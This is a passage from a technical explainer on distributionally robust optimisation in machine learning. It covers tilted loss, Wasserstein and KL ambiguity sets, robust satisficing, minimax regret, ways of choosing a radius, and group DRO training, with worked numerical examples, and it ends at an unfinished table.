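A small t makes departures expensive and keeps Q near P. The maximum turns out to equal (1/t) · log E_P[exp(t · loss)]. To see why, write Z for E_P[exp(t · loss)], and let Q* be the distribution that gives each case the probability p · exp(t · loss)/Z. Substituting Q* into the definition of the divergence gives

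D(Q‖Q*) = D(Q‖P) − t · E_Q[loss] + log Z

and rearranging gives

E_Q[loss] − (1/t) · D(Q‖P) = (1/t) · log Z − (1/t) · D(Q‖Q*)

A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when Q = Q*, where it equals (1/t) · log Z. The worst distribution is therefore Q*, which multiplies each case's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, call this quantity the tilted loss. As t approaches 0 it becomes the average, and as t grows it approaches the maximum. For small t it is roughly the average plus t/2 times the variance of the losses, so it penalises models whose performance is uneven. The tilted loss also appears under a hard limit r on the KL divergence, where the worst loss is the minimum over positive t of the tilted loss plus r/t.

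The table gives the scores of models A and B at several settings of the three dials.

| Criterion | Setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Weight on worst group | w = 0.022 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| | w = 0.1 | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| CVaR | α = 0.775 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| | α = 0.5 | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| | α = 0.2 | 22.5% | 11.0% |
| Tilted loss | t = 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| | t = 5 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
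| | t = 20 | 45.0% | 9.1% |
| Worst group | | 60.0% | 20.0% |

The tilted loss favours model A when t is below about 1 and model B when t is above it. The adversary's choice of worst-case distribution depends on the model. At t = 5, rare cases make up 47 percent of that distribution for A but only 9 percent for B, because the adversary has less to exploit in B.

Li and colleagues show that a negative tilt t shrinks the influence of high-loss cases, which is useful when those cases are errors in the data. Any criterion that adds weight to high losses, including a positive tilt, can emphasise a wrongly labelled scan as well as a rare disease, because both can produce a high loss. An engineer therefore has to judge whether errors or rare cases are more common before choosing the sign of t.

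The exponential also makes this criterion sensitive to extreme losses. Duchi and Namkoong note that the KL worst case is finite only if the average of the exponential is finite, which fails for heavy-tailed loss distributions.

### Kinds of case that the data lack

The criteria so far protect against new mixtures of cases seen in training. They multiply the probability of each case by some factor, so a kind of case with probability zero stays at zero. Dietterich's insect classifier could have had the lowest possible CVaR at every α and still had no protection against twigs.

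If a distribution Q gives any probability to something that P rules out, the ratio q/p is infinite there, and so is the KL divergence of Q from P. A KL ambiguity set of any finite radius around P therefore excludes every such Q, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by letting cases move. It is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting every case by 0.1 requires a radius of 0.1, and so does shifting one case in a hundred by 10. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains, a radius of zero gives the average over the sample, and a radius at least as large as the greatest distance between two possible cases gives classical worst-case optimisation.

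The worst case over a Wasserstein set has a dual form, which Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, take from earlier work by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. It is the smallest value, over all prices k ≥ 0, of

k · r + the average over training cases z_i of max over z of [loss(z) − k · distance(z, z_i)]

Each training case can move to any position z, but pays k for each unit of distance. Now suppose that the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it never changes by more than L per unit of distance. At a price of k = L no move is worth making, so the worst case is at most

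average loss + r · L

If the loss can keep rising at the rate L without limit, any lower penalty rate for moving the data makes the maximum infinite, so the bound is exact. For a linear model, L depends on the size of the coefficients, so protecting against moved data amounts to regularisation, the standard practice of penalising large coefficients to prevent overfitting.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) proved a version of this result for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a linear boundary and a margin on either side. In Dietterich's description, minimising the total training loss plus λ times the norm of the coefficients gives the same classifier as minimising the total loss against an adversary who can move the training inputs by a combined distance of λ. Moving an input by a distance d adds at most d times the norm to its loss. The adversary can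 reach this maximum by using the whole distance λ on one case that already lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of it. With N training cases, a combined distance of λ is an average of λ/N per case, which corresponds to the Wasserstein radius.

The extent of this protection depends on what is allowed to move. Steinhardt's line y = x − 1/6, fitted to the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, has an average absolute error of 0.064. If inputs can move but the recorded answers cannot, L is the line's slope, which is 1, so the worst case is 0.064 + r. The flat line y = 1/4 has an average error of 0.25 and a slope of zero, so its worst case stays at 0.25, which is lower than the sloping line's once r exceeds about 0.19. But this criterion guards against noisy inputs, and the flat line does worse when the inputs instead continue along the curve. At x = 3, where the curve reaches 9, the flat line is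 off by 8.75 and the sloping one by 6.2.

If the answers can move as well, a large enough set does include the true behaviour. Moving one case in a hundred from (1, 1) to (3, 9) uses a radius of about 0.1, counting horizontal and vertical distance together. Moving it to (3, −7) uses the same radius, so the set includes both the truth and its mirror image and gives no reason to expect one over the other. The worst-case loss of each line is now its average loss plus the radius r, so the radius no longer affects the choice between them.

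In the insect example, the adversary could alter a photograph of a stonefly until it looked like a twig, but the recorded answer would still be "insect". A Wasserstein set can contain new inputs, but it can't provide the correct responses to them.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) also reports that Wasserstein problems are hard to solve for deep networks, and that the usual approximations make the model too cautious by allowing many unrealistic distributions. Wen and Yang build the ambiguity set from a generative model, such as an image generator trained on the same data. The adversary can change the generator's parameters as long as the generator still reproduces the training data well. This condition bounds the divergence in the other direction, D(P‖Q), which can stay finite when Q contains cases that P lacks. Under shifted conditions,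 their method did better at forecasting and image classification than earlier robust methods based on generative models. The adversary can still add only cases that a generator fitted to the old data can produce, so a twig is likely to appear only if the generator has learned something about twigs.

### A target in place of a set

A radius has no natural unit, and DRO offers no guarantee if the true distribution lies outside the set. Long and colleagues propose robust satisficing, after the word that the economist Herbert Simon used for settling on an option that is good enough. The engineer states an acceptable loss τ and then looks for the model with the smallest k such that

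E_Q[loss] ≤ τ + k · D(Q, P) for every distribution Q

The number k is the model's fragility, the rate at which its loss can exceed the target τ as conditions move away from training. Since D is zero when Q = P, the model has to meet the target under the training distribution. The parameter to choose is now τ. If τ equals the lowest achievable average loss, only the ERM solution meets the target. If τ equals the lowest achievable worst-case loss, the minimax model has a fragility of zero.

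For models A and B, let D be the total variation distance between group shares, which is the fraction of cases that change group. With τ at 7.5 percent, both models meet the target. Moving a fraction d of all cases from the common group to the rare one raises A's error by 0.58d, so its excess over the target, per unit of distance, is

(0.061 + 0.58d − 0.075) / d = 0.58 − 0.014/d

This is largest when every common case has moved, at d = 0.8, which gives A a fragility of 0.56. B's fragility is 0.14 − 0.005/0.8, or 0.13. B is therefore the better choice, and its error is guaranteed to stay below 7.5 percent plus 0.13 times the distance. If the rare share rises from 5 to 20 percent at the expense of common cases, the distance is 0.15 and the bound is 9.5 percent, close to the actual error of 9.1 percent. With τ at 6.5 percent, only A meets the target, so the engineer has to choose it regardless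 of its fragility.

Total variation stays finite when a new kind of case appears, so the bound can cover a fourth kind if we supply its loss. If we cautiously assume that both models get every such case wrong, the fragilities become 0.96 for A and 0.93 for B, and most of B's advantage disappears. The bound is valid, but it comes almost entirely from this assumption and is of very little help in deciding which model is better.

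Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024) prove in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* that, when the KL divergence replaces D, fragility is the smallest λ for which the tilted loss with t = 1/λ stays within the target. The engineer chooses an acceptable loss, which determines the tilt. At a target of 7.5 percent, fragility is 0.72 for A and 0.13 for B. Yan and colleagues also split fragility into one part for changes in group shares and another for changes within groups, which covers some of what a weight on the worst group misses.

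Their method still doesn't solve the problem of unseen cases, since the bound gives no guarantee wherever the divergence is infinite. One of their results uses Laplace smoothing, which gives every possible outcome a small probability in advance. Smoothing requires a complete list of the outcomes, and they note that it biases the estimate.

Other researchers have changed what fragility measures. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) defines an index that penalises confident mistakes, and distinguishes classifiers that score the same on standard metrics. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) replaces the distance between distributions with a score for how far the outcome fell from the prediction, and so limits the loss in each instance instead of the expected loss. For Wasserstein distance, *Statistical Properties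 of Robust Satisficing* (2024) gives an upper bound on fragility that depends on the Lipschitz constant, which also acts as a regulariser in DRO.

Critics question whether satisficing adds anything new. Kurtz and van Parys call it "robust formulations in disguise". They prove that when the loss and the set of available decisions satisfy certain convexity conditions, some satisficing solution is also the DRO solution for some radius. In their hub example, a target 4 percent above the lowest cost gives the same site as DRO with a radius of 0.1. Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, study a pricing problem where a seller doesn't know how much buyers are willing to pay. They find that both methods recommend the same randomised prices for a suitable pairing of radius and target.

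The match can fail without convexity, for example when the engineer chooses among a few finished models. Suppose that a model C errs on 3.75 percent of common cases, 9 percent of less common ones and 45 percent of rare ones, an average of 6.6 percent. Only A and C meet a target of 6.8 percent, and C has the lower fragility. But DRO does not choose C at any total variation radius, because A has the lowest worst-case error at small radii and B has the lowest at larger ones. This happens because a mixture of A and B does better than C. If the engineer flipped a coin for each case to decide which of the two to use, the average error would be 6.55 percent and the error on rare cases 40 percent. Allowing such mixtures makes the set of choices convex, and C is then no longer chosen under either criterion.

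Even where satisficing and DRO can produce the same decision, the engineer has to choose a target for satisficing and a radius for DRO. Long and colleagues argue that people find a target easier to interpret, and in their tests on investment portfolios and stock allocation, satisficing performed better on new data. Ma and colleagues found that satisficing earned the seller more when most buyers placed a low value on the product or when plentiful data kept the radius small, while DRO did better in the other cases.

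Satisficing can also have no solution. In the hub problem, frustration grows with the square of distance, whereas the Wasserstein distance grows only in proportion to how far customers are moved. Moving one customer in a million a million miles away requires a radius of only 1, but adds about a million to the average frustration. If the region is unbounded, no finite k satisfies the condition, and DRO fails for the same reason at any positive radius.

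### Measuring loss against the best available choice

DRO and satisficing can both penalise a model for difficulty that no model could overcome. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with two possible distributions. In one the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 and is scored by squared error.

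| | Loss if outcome is always 0.1 | Loss if outcome is 0 or 1 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Predict 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6, because random noise makes losses high in the second distribution whatever the prediction. Regret subtracts the lowest loss available in each distribution before looking for the worst one:

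max over Q in the set of { E_Q[loss of f] − min over f′ of E_Q[loss of f′] }

Minimax regret gives 0.3, which is nearly as good as 0.6 on the noisy distribution and much better on the other. The size of the set again controls the balance between the average and the worst case, and a set containing only the training distribution reduces the criterion to ERM.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours DRO. Model 1 has losses of 0 and 1 under two distributions, model 2 has 0.5 and 0.9, and model 3 has slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. Minimax regret chooses model 2 because model 3 has slightly higher regret under the first distribution. DRO chooses model 3, which is more sensible because it is almost as good as model 2 under the first distribution and far better under the second. Agarwal and Zhang's guarantees assume that every possible distribution is a reweighting of the training data,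 so minimax regret in this form also does not cover new kinds of case.

Suppose less common cases stay at 15 percent, the share of rare cases can be anything from zero to some maximum, and common cases make up the rest. DRO switches from model A to model B when that maximum exceeds 7 percent, while minimax regret switches only when it exceeds 14 percent. Minimax regret switches later because it also counts the 3.1 percentage points that B would lose relative to A if there were no rare cases.

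Kurtz and van Parys see it as a flaw that minimax regret, a criterion meant for protection, also penalises missed gains in favourable conditions. In their hub example, the site with the lowest worst-case regret did worse than the site chosen by trusting the forecast, both when the forecast was right and in the worst case at every radius they examined. For most problems, minimax regret is also much harder to compute than DRO.

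Their own proposal measures, at each radius, the gap between a decision's worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss that any decision could achieve. It chooses the decision whose largest gap across all radii is smallest, so nobody has to pick a radius in advance. Between models A and B, with total variation as the distance, this criterion chooses B. B's gap is largest at radius zero, where it is 0.9 percentage points, whereas A's reaches 40 points when every case is rare. Kurtz and van Parys show that a small gap isn't always possible. If customers could be anywhere along an endless road, no hub stays within a fixed margin of the best one at every radius. They therefore let the permitted gap grow with the radius, and the engineer has to decide how fast.

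## Deciding how large a change to guard against

If a criterion has an adjustable setting, such as the radius in DRO, the engineer must choose its value. Training data help with only part of this choice.

### The break-even share for models A and B

Let s be the share of rare cases, keep less common cases at 15 percent, and let common cases make up the rest. The average errors are then

model A: 0.032 + 0.58s

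model B: 0.063 + 0.14s

Choosing B raises error by 0.9 percentage points when the rare share is 5 percent, below the break-even share of about 7 percent, and lowers it by 5.7 points when the rare share is 20 percent.

Both errors are linear in s, so an engineer who cares about the average error over many deployments needs only the mean of s. Suppose the share rises to 20 percent with probability q and otherwise stays at 5 percent. B is then the better choice if q exceeds about 14 percent. DRO does not use q, and it selects B whenever the highest permitted share exceeds 7 percent.

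The choice of model changes at a total variation radius of 0.02, which corresponds to two cases in a hundred changing from common to rare. A rough estimate of the radius is enough here, because 0.03 and 0.3 lead to the same model. Training needs a more precise estimate, since each radius can produce a different model.

The same budget can also mean different things. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) compare sets in which the adversary deletes easy cases, adds hard ones, or does both. Deleting gives CVaR, adding gives Huber's contamination model, and doing both gives total variation. With a budget of 5 percent, the worst-case errors of A and B are:

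| What the adversary may do | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the easiest 5 percent of cases | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Replace 5 percent of every kind with rare cases | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| Replace the easiest 5 percent with rare cases | 9.0% | 7.7% |

If the adversary can only delete, A is still the better choice. An engineer who carries a 5 percent figure over from one criterion to another can therefore choose the wrong model.

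### Sampling error and real shift

A radius can allow for sampling error, which is the difference between the training cases and the distribution they came from. It can also allow for a real change in the distribution between training and use. Collecting more training data reduces the sampling error but not the real change.

Suppose the 5 percent figure comes from 400 training cases. With 95 percent confidence, the true share lies between about 3 and 7 percent, so it could already be at the break-even point. With 10,000 cases, the range narrows to 4.6–5.4 percent, and sampling error is no longer a reason to choose B. With either sample, next winter's share could still fall outside the range.

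The classical rule for a Wasserstein radius deals only with sampling error. It comes from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, sets it out. The ambiguity set must contain the true training distribution with probability at least 1 − β. For n cases with d numbers each, and n large enough, the rule gives

r = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂·n) )^(1/max(2, d))

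where c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how heavy the distribution's tails are. The radius thus shrinks like n^(−1/max(2, d)). In ten dimensions, halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, because the cases have to fill the space and halving the gaps between points in ten dimensions takes that many more points. Guo notes that the formula also ignores how difficult the actual data are.

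Later results show that the radius can shrink at a rate of n^(−1/2) in any dimension, so halving it takes only four times as much data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these results. They reach this rate by placing a weaker requirement on the set. One, for example, requires only that the set contain some distribution with the same best model as the true distribution.

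At either rate, the radius goes to zero as data accumulate. Li and colleagues point out that most DRO theory assumes a shrinking radius, which protects against overfitting but not against a lasting shift. An engineer who followed the n^(−1/2) rule with millions of cases would have almost no protection against new conditions.

### What protection costs under the new conditions

Li and colleagues bound the excess loss, or regret, that a model trained on one distribution has under another. They assume that losses are bounded and change by at most L per unit of distance, and that no two cases are more than a fixed distance apart.

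Let D be the Wasserstein distance between the training distribution and the new one. Moving from one to the other changes any model's expected loss by at most L·D. On the training distribution, the ERM model's expected loss is the lowest available there, J_S, plus some sampling error. Subtracting J_T, the lowest loss available under the new conditions, gives

excess loss of ERM ≤ L·D + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error

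The gap J_S − J_T depends only on whether the new conditions are easier or harder, not on the method. The sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2) because the proof requires estimating only the models' expected losses, not the whole distribution. Both terms also appear in the bounds for DRO and satisficing, with different constants in the sampling error, but each of these methods replaces L·D with a different term.

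| Method | Cost of the shift | Price of protection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L·D | none |
| DRO with radius r | L·(D − r), or zero if r exceeds D | how much an adversary with radius r can raise the loss of the best training-distribution model |
| Satisficing with a target ε above the lowest training loss | k·D | ε |

DRO reduces how much of the distance between the training and deployment distributions can add to the loss, whereas satisficing counts the full distance but reduces the rate at which loss grows with it. This rate is lower because the fragility k is never more than L.

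For DRO, the bound is lowest when r equals D. While r is below D, raising it by a small amount h lowers the bound's shift term by L·h and raises its robustness term by at most L·h. The robustness term rises by no more than this because every distribution in the larger set lies within h of one in the smaller set. Once r reaches D, the shift term is zero, and raising r further can only raise the robustness term.

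Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a problem where the only decision is a number x between 0 and 1. The loss is |1 − x·z|, and z was always 1 in training. ERM picks x = 1, which had no loss in training. DRO also picks x = 1 at any radius below 1, and its bound is never better than ERM's. At a radius above 1, DRO picks x = 0, which makes the loss 1 for every z. This is an extreme case of a radius so large that it makes the model useless.

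Satisficing with a tolerance ε of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. Its loss is 0.6 whether z stays at 1 or moves to 4, while ERM's loss is 0 if z stays at 1 and 3 if z moves to 4.

### Knowing the size or the direction of a shift

The better method depends on what the engineer knows. If the engineer knows the size D of the shift but not its direction, the natural radius for DRO is D. For satisficing, Li and colleagues set the target to the worst loss that the ERM model could suffer within distance D. With these settings, protection adds about the same loss to both methods' bounds. The shift adds nothing more to DRO's bound but adds k·D to satisficing's, so DRO has the lower bound.

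One experiment compared distributionally robust optimization (DRO), satisficing and empirical risk minimization (ERM) for a firm that stocks two products before it knows demand, where running short of one product costs more than running short of the other. Over 500 random directions of shift, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing. Satisficing did worse than ERM overall and fell further behind as the shift grew.

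The opposite case is an engineer who knows the direction but has to guess the size, such as a retailer who expects demand to rise. Li and colleagues set DRO's radius to the guessed distance, and the satisficing target to the ERM model's loss at the guessed distribution. The price of protection is then lower for satisficing, because DRO also guards against distributions that lie at the same distance in other directions. Satisficing also has the lower cost of shift if

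guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

If k is half of L, for example, this requires a guess of at most half the true distance. If the guess is right or too large, DRO loses no performance to the shift but gives up more for protection, and the bounds do not show which method is better.

In a second test, ten shops ordered stock in advance and could later move goods between shops or place emergency orders at 30 per unit, and demand rose in a known direction. When the guessed size of the change was far too small and advance stock was cheap, satisficing cost less in total than DRO. When the guess was too large, the price of advance stock mattered more. At 5 per unit, DRO ordered so much that it cost more than ERM, while at 20 per unit it could cost less than satisficing.

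These comparisons are between upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules for turning knowledge into a radius or a target may not be the best. The results of the two tests mostly agree with the theory, but both tests concern stocking decisions, where the shift only raised or lowered demand.

### Why training data cannot supply the size

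Li and colleagues assume the engineer has partial knowledge because the problem has no solution without it. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021) argue in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* that training data alone cannot prepare a model for an arbitrary unknown shift.

Zhao's argument about two worlds with identical training data also applies to the radius. If the rare share stays at 5 percent in one future and rises to 20 percent in another, any rule that computes the radius from the training data leads to the same model in both. Choosing A adds 5.7 points of error in one future, and choosing B adds 0.9 points in the other, so deciding between them requires a judgement about the futures.

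Cross-validation on random subsets of the training data cannot show how large a change to guard against. The held-out cases come from the training distribution, so this method selects the radius that best handles sampling error. Chen and colleagues make the same point about contamination, noting that the fraction of future cases that will come from a different distribution cannot be determined from training data alone.

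### Sources of information about the shift

An engineer with data from several places or periods can hold out whole environments instead of random cases, train on the rest at several radii, and keep the radius that works best on the held-out environments.

Chen and colleagues applied their robust criterion to California house prices. They trained on the eastern half of the data, tuned their settings by holding out blocks of land within it, and tested on the westernmost fifth, leaving a gap between the two regions. The criterion puts weight 1 − ε on the average loss and ε on the worst loss within a region that contains most of the data. Without that restriction, a single absurd case could make the worst loss infinite. Their average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for Wasserstein DRO and $127,000 for ERM. CVaR's was $130,000, so a robust criterion can still do worse than ERM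 in a new region. The tuning included no western houses, so it could work only to the extent that eastern blocks differed from each other in the way that east differs from west.

Measurements of past shifts are another guide. Suppose the rare share over five winters was 3, 4, 5, 5 and 12 percent. The mean is 5.8 percent, so an engineer who wants the lowest average error would choose A. In the worst winter, however, A errs on 10.2 percent of cases and B on 8.0 percent, so an engineer who must keep the error below 9 percent every winter needs B. A radius based only on the four mild winters would have been too small for its guarantee to cover the fifth.

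Past data can also make a Wasserstein radius too large. In many dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart, so the measured distance between two years' data overstates the change. The distance between two random halves of one year's data shows how much of the measured distance is sampling error.

Experts can often state limits that are missing from the data. Sutter and colleagues give the example of a heart-disease study with too many elderly men, where doctors know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. Their method finds the distribution closest to the training data, in KL divergence, that satisfies the stated limits, then builds an ambiguity set around it. The expert's limit accounts for the shift, so the set's radius has to cover only sampling error.

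For instance, if an expert says that rare cases will make up at least 15 percent, the closest distribution has exactly 15 percent and keeps the other two kinds in their old proportion. Model A then errs on 11.8 percent of cases and model B on 8.4 percent. The method's guarantee assumes that the new distribution is the closest one that satisfies the expert's limit. If the rare share rises to 30 percent, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the expert was right.

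When several sources of information exist, *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) builds one ambiguity set for each and protects only against distributions that lie in all of them. It matches each set to the flaw in its source. For data with outliers, it suggests a total variation set whose radius is the fraction of outliers, and for data from a different population, a Wasserstein set whose radius is the size of the difference.

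Suppose a hospital's records allow a rare share of 3 to 10 percent, and regional statistics allow 6 to 15 percent. Together they allow only 6 to 10 percent, and model A's worst error over that range is 9.0 percent. Over a single set covering both ranges, from 3 to 15 percent, it would be 11.9 percent. If the sources contradict each other, no distribution satisfies them all, and for some kinds of set, checking for this is computationally intractable in general. Şen and colleagues use tractable approximations, which in one test roughly halved a classifier's excess loss compared with training on a single set.

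### Learned and regional radii

Researchers have also tried to predict the radius. Guo's method uses one model to forecast the distribution and another to set a radius around the forecast. A calibration step then adjusts the radius so that the set of distributions within it contains the true one with a chosen probability. In tests on inventory and investment problems, calibration made the sets more reliable but did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions. The calibration also assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable, which a real shift can violate.

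*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) applies the idea to portfolios of 20 large US stocks. The learned radius rose in volatile markets and fell in calm ones. It averaged 24.3 and the portfolio returned 26.3 percent a year, compared with 35.4 and 27.5 percent for the best fixed radius. The learned radius was meant to cover 90 percent of forecast errors but covered only 76 percent. When Guo removed the calibration term and trained only for good decisions, the radius shrank to 1, which was too small to cover any forecast errors, and the portfolio lost 10.6 percent a year.

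*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses separate calibration data to correct a fitted model. The radius of its ambiguity set is the sum of two errors, one from estimating the correction and one from representing the distribution with a finite number of scenarios. Both errors vanish as the calibration data and the number of scenarios grow, so this radius, too, allows for estimation error but not for a later change.

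A single radius also lets the adversary use its whole budget wherever that does most harm. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead divide the space of cases into regions and give each its own budget. They set the budgets by simulation:

1. They choose a family of distributions that could be the true one.
2. They draw many data sets from each and measure how far each data set lies from its source.
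3. For each distribution, they find the smallest radius that covers a chosen share of the data sets, and they keep the largest of these radii.

The same procedure can set separate budgets for several regions, with the budgets kept in fixed proportions. In an example about siting two fire stations from 100 recorded incidents, with 70 percent coverage, the single radius was 0.319 and the three regional budgets were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The regional budgets add up to more than the single radius, but they stop the adversary from concentrating the whole budget on one station's district. The simulation again measures sampling error only for distributions in the chosen family.

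### When the worst cases are errors in the data

Wrongly labelled cases can distort CVaR and similar criteria even when the engineer knows which groups need protection. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) traced the poor results of DRO on real data to this problem. Zhai and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Both methods became stable after they removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training cases that ERM fitted worst. When they then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, ERM became slightly worse and the two DRO methods became much worse.

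Their remedy is to discard the small fraction ε of each training batch with the highest losses and apply DRO to the rest. They tested it on CelebA, a set of face photographs, by training models to recognise blond hair. Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups was 54 percent with ERM, 66 percent with CVaR and 72 percent with CVaR after filtering. Average accuracy fell from 95 percent with ERM to 83 percent with plain CVaR.

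The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8 percent of the data, so in theory α should be 0.008. In the tests, the filtered methods did best at an α of about 0.25. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5 percent of the data are outliers. If those outliers have the highest losses, they make up five eighths of the worst 0.8 percent but only 2 percent of the worst quarter. Setting α to 0.008 to protect the smallest group fully would then have meant training mostly on outliers.

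Filtering can also go wrong by discarding too few or too many cases. As Zhai and colleagues discarded more cases, accuracy on the worst group first rose and then fell, as one would expect if the filter had begun to remove genuine hard cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the training algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

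Zhai and colleagues chose among their models by accuracy on the worst group in a validation set, which requires a group label for every validation case. They also tried selecting models without these labels, for example by lowest CVaR, but found no satisfactory strategy. Labelling the groups in a modest validation set may therefore help an engineer more than a more elaborate rule for choosing the radius.

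## Training a predictor for the chosen criterion

Training with ERM is easy because the objective is an average over cases, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. A worst-case objective is harder to train on because it also contains an adversary that weights the cases, and the adversary's best weights depend on how the current model does on all the data. The usual method alternates between moving weight towards the cases on which the model does badly and updating the model on the reweighted data.

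### Group DRO, step by step

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed a widely used version for known groups. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. Average loss is linear in the groups' shares, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, and training aims to minimise the loss on whichever group that is. Every training case needs a group label, but the finished model makes predictions without one.

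The simplest approach would be to train at each step on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. They instead gave each group g a weight q_g that changes gradually. With m groups, every weight starts at 1/m, and each step has four parts:

1. Draw a group g at random, and a case from that group.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(γ · loss), where the loss is the model's loss on that case and γ is a step size.
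3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the case, by an amount proportional to q_g.

In practice each step uses a batch of cases, so several weights can change at once. Suppose training has reached model A, and let its loss on each group equal its error rate, which is 0.02 on common cases, 0.10 on less common ones and 0.60 on rare ones. With γ = 1, the three weights grow by factors of 1.02, 1.11 and 1.82. After normalising, they are 0.26, 0.28 and 0.46. Rare cases make up 5 percent of the training data but now have 46 percent of the influence on the next update. If that update does not lower their error rate, the next round raises their weight to 59 percent. If it produces model B, which errs on 20 percent of rare cases, their weight rises only to 49 percent.

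For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that averaging the models over T steps gives a model whose worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but the algorithm worked well on them. It added less than 5 percent to the training time.

With convex losses, training with the right fixed weights can give the DRO solution, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem first. With non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting produces a model with a loss of 1 on one of the points.

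### Estimating the worst fraction from a small batch

CVaR and the chi-squared criterion have no named groups, so the adversary weights individual cases. Computing those weights exactly takes a pass over the whole training set for every update. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies the shortcut of applying the criterion to each small batch as if it were the whole data set. For CVaR, this means averaging the losses on the worst fraction α of the batch.

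The shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose one case in five has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so that the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1. In a batch of five, the worst fifth is a single case. Its loss is 1 if the batch contains any hard case, which happens 67 percent of the time, so the estimate averages 0.67. With larger batches the average estimate rises:

| Batch size | Average estimate (true value 1) |
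|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.96 |

The shortcut underestimates CVaR on average because it minimises over the threshold η in the dual formula separately for each batch, whereas the true CVaR uses one threshold for all the data. The tilted loss has a similar bias, because the logarithm of a batch average is on average below the logarithm of the true average.

Levy and colleagues prove that the bias for CVaR shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn) for batches of n cases, so protecting a smaller fraction takes a larger batch. For a chi-squared penalty, the bias shrinks faster, like 1/n. Treating η as one more model parameter removes the bias when training for CVaR, but in theory the number of loss evaluations then grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α. For a hard chi-squared limit, earlier researchers reported that this approach failed to converge in practice.

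The bias mattered less in experiments than the theory allows. Levy and colleagues trained only the final, linear layer of image classifiers, on features from a pretrained network. With batches of 50 to 5,000 images, they came within 2 percent of the best objective using 9 to 36 times less computation than with full passes over the data. On a set of 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones, the robust criteria reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5 to 27 percent compared with ERM, with almost no increase in average loss. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

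The gains were mainly in logarithmic loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, and less in accuracy. *DRO* (2025), which introduces a Python library for these methods, attributes their limited use to a lack of general software and the difficulty of min-max problems.

### When the network fits every training case

A large neural network can fit its training data so well that the loss on every group is close to zero. Any weighted average of those losses is then also close to zero, so the weights in group DRO hardly affect the model. The model can still fail on new cases from a small group, because it may have memorised that group's few training examples.

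Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three data sets, each containing a shortcut. Waterbirds consists of photographed birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most of its waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test cases.

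| Training | Data set | ERM | Group DRO |
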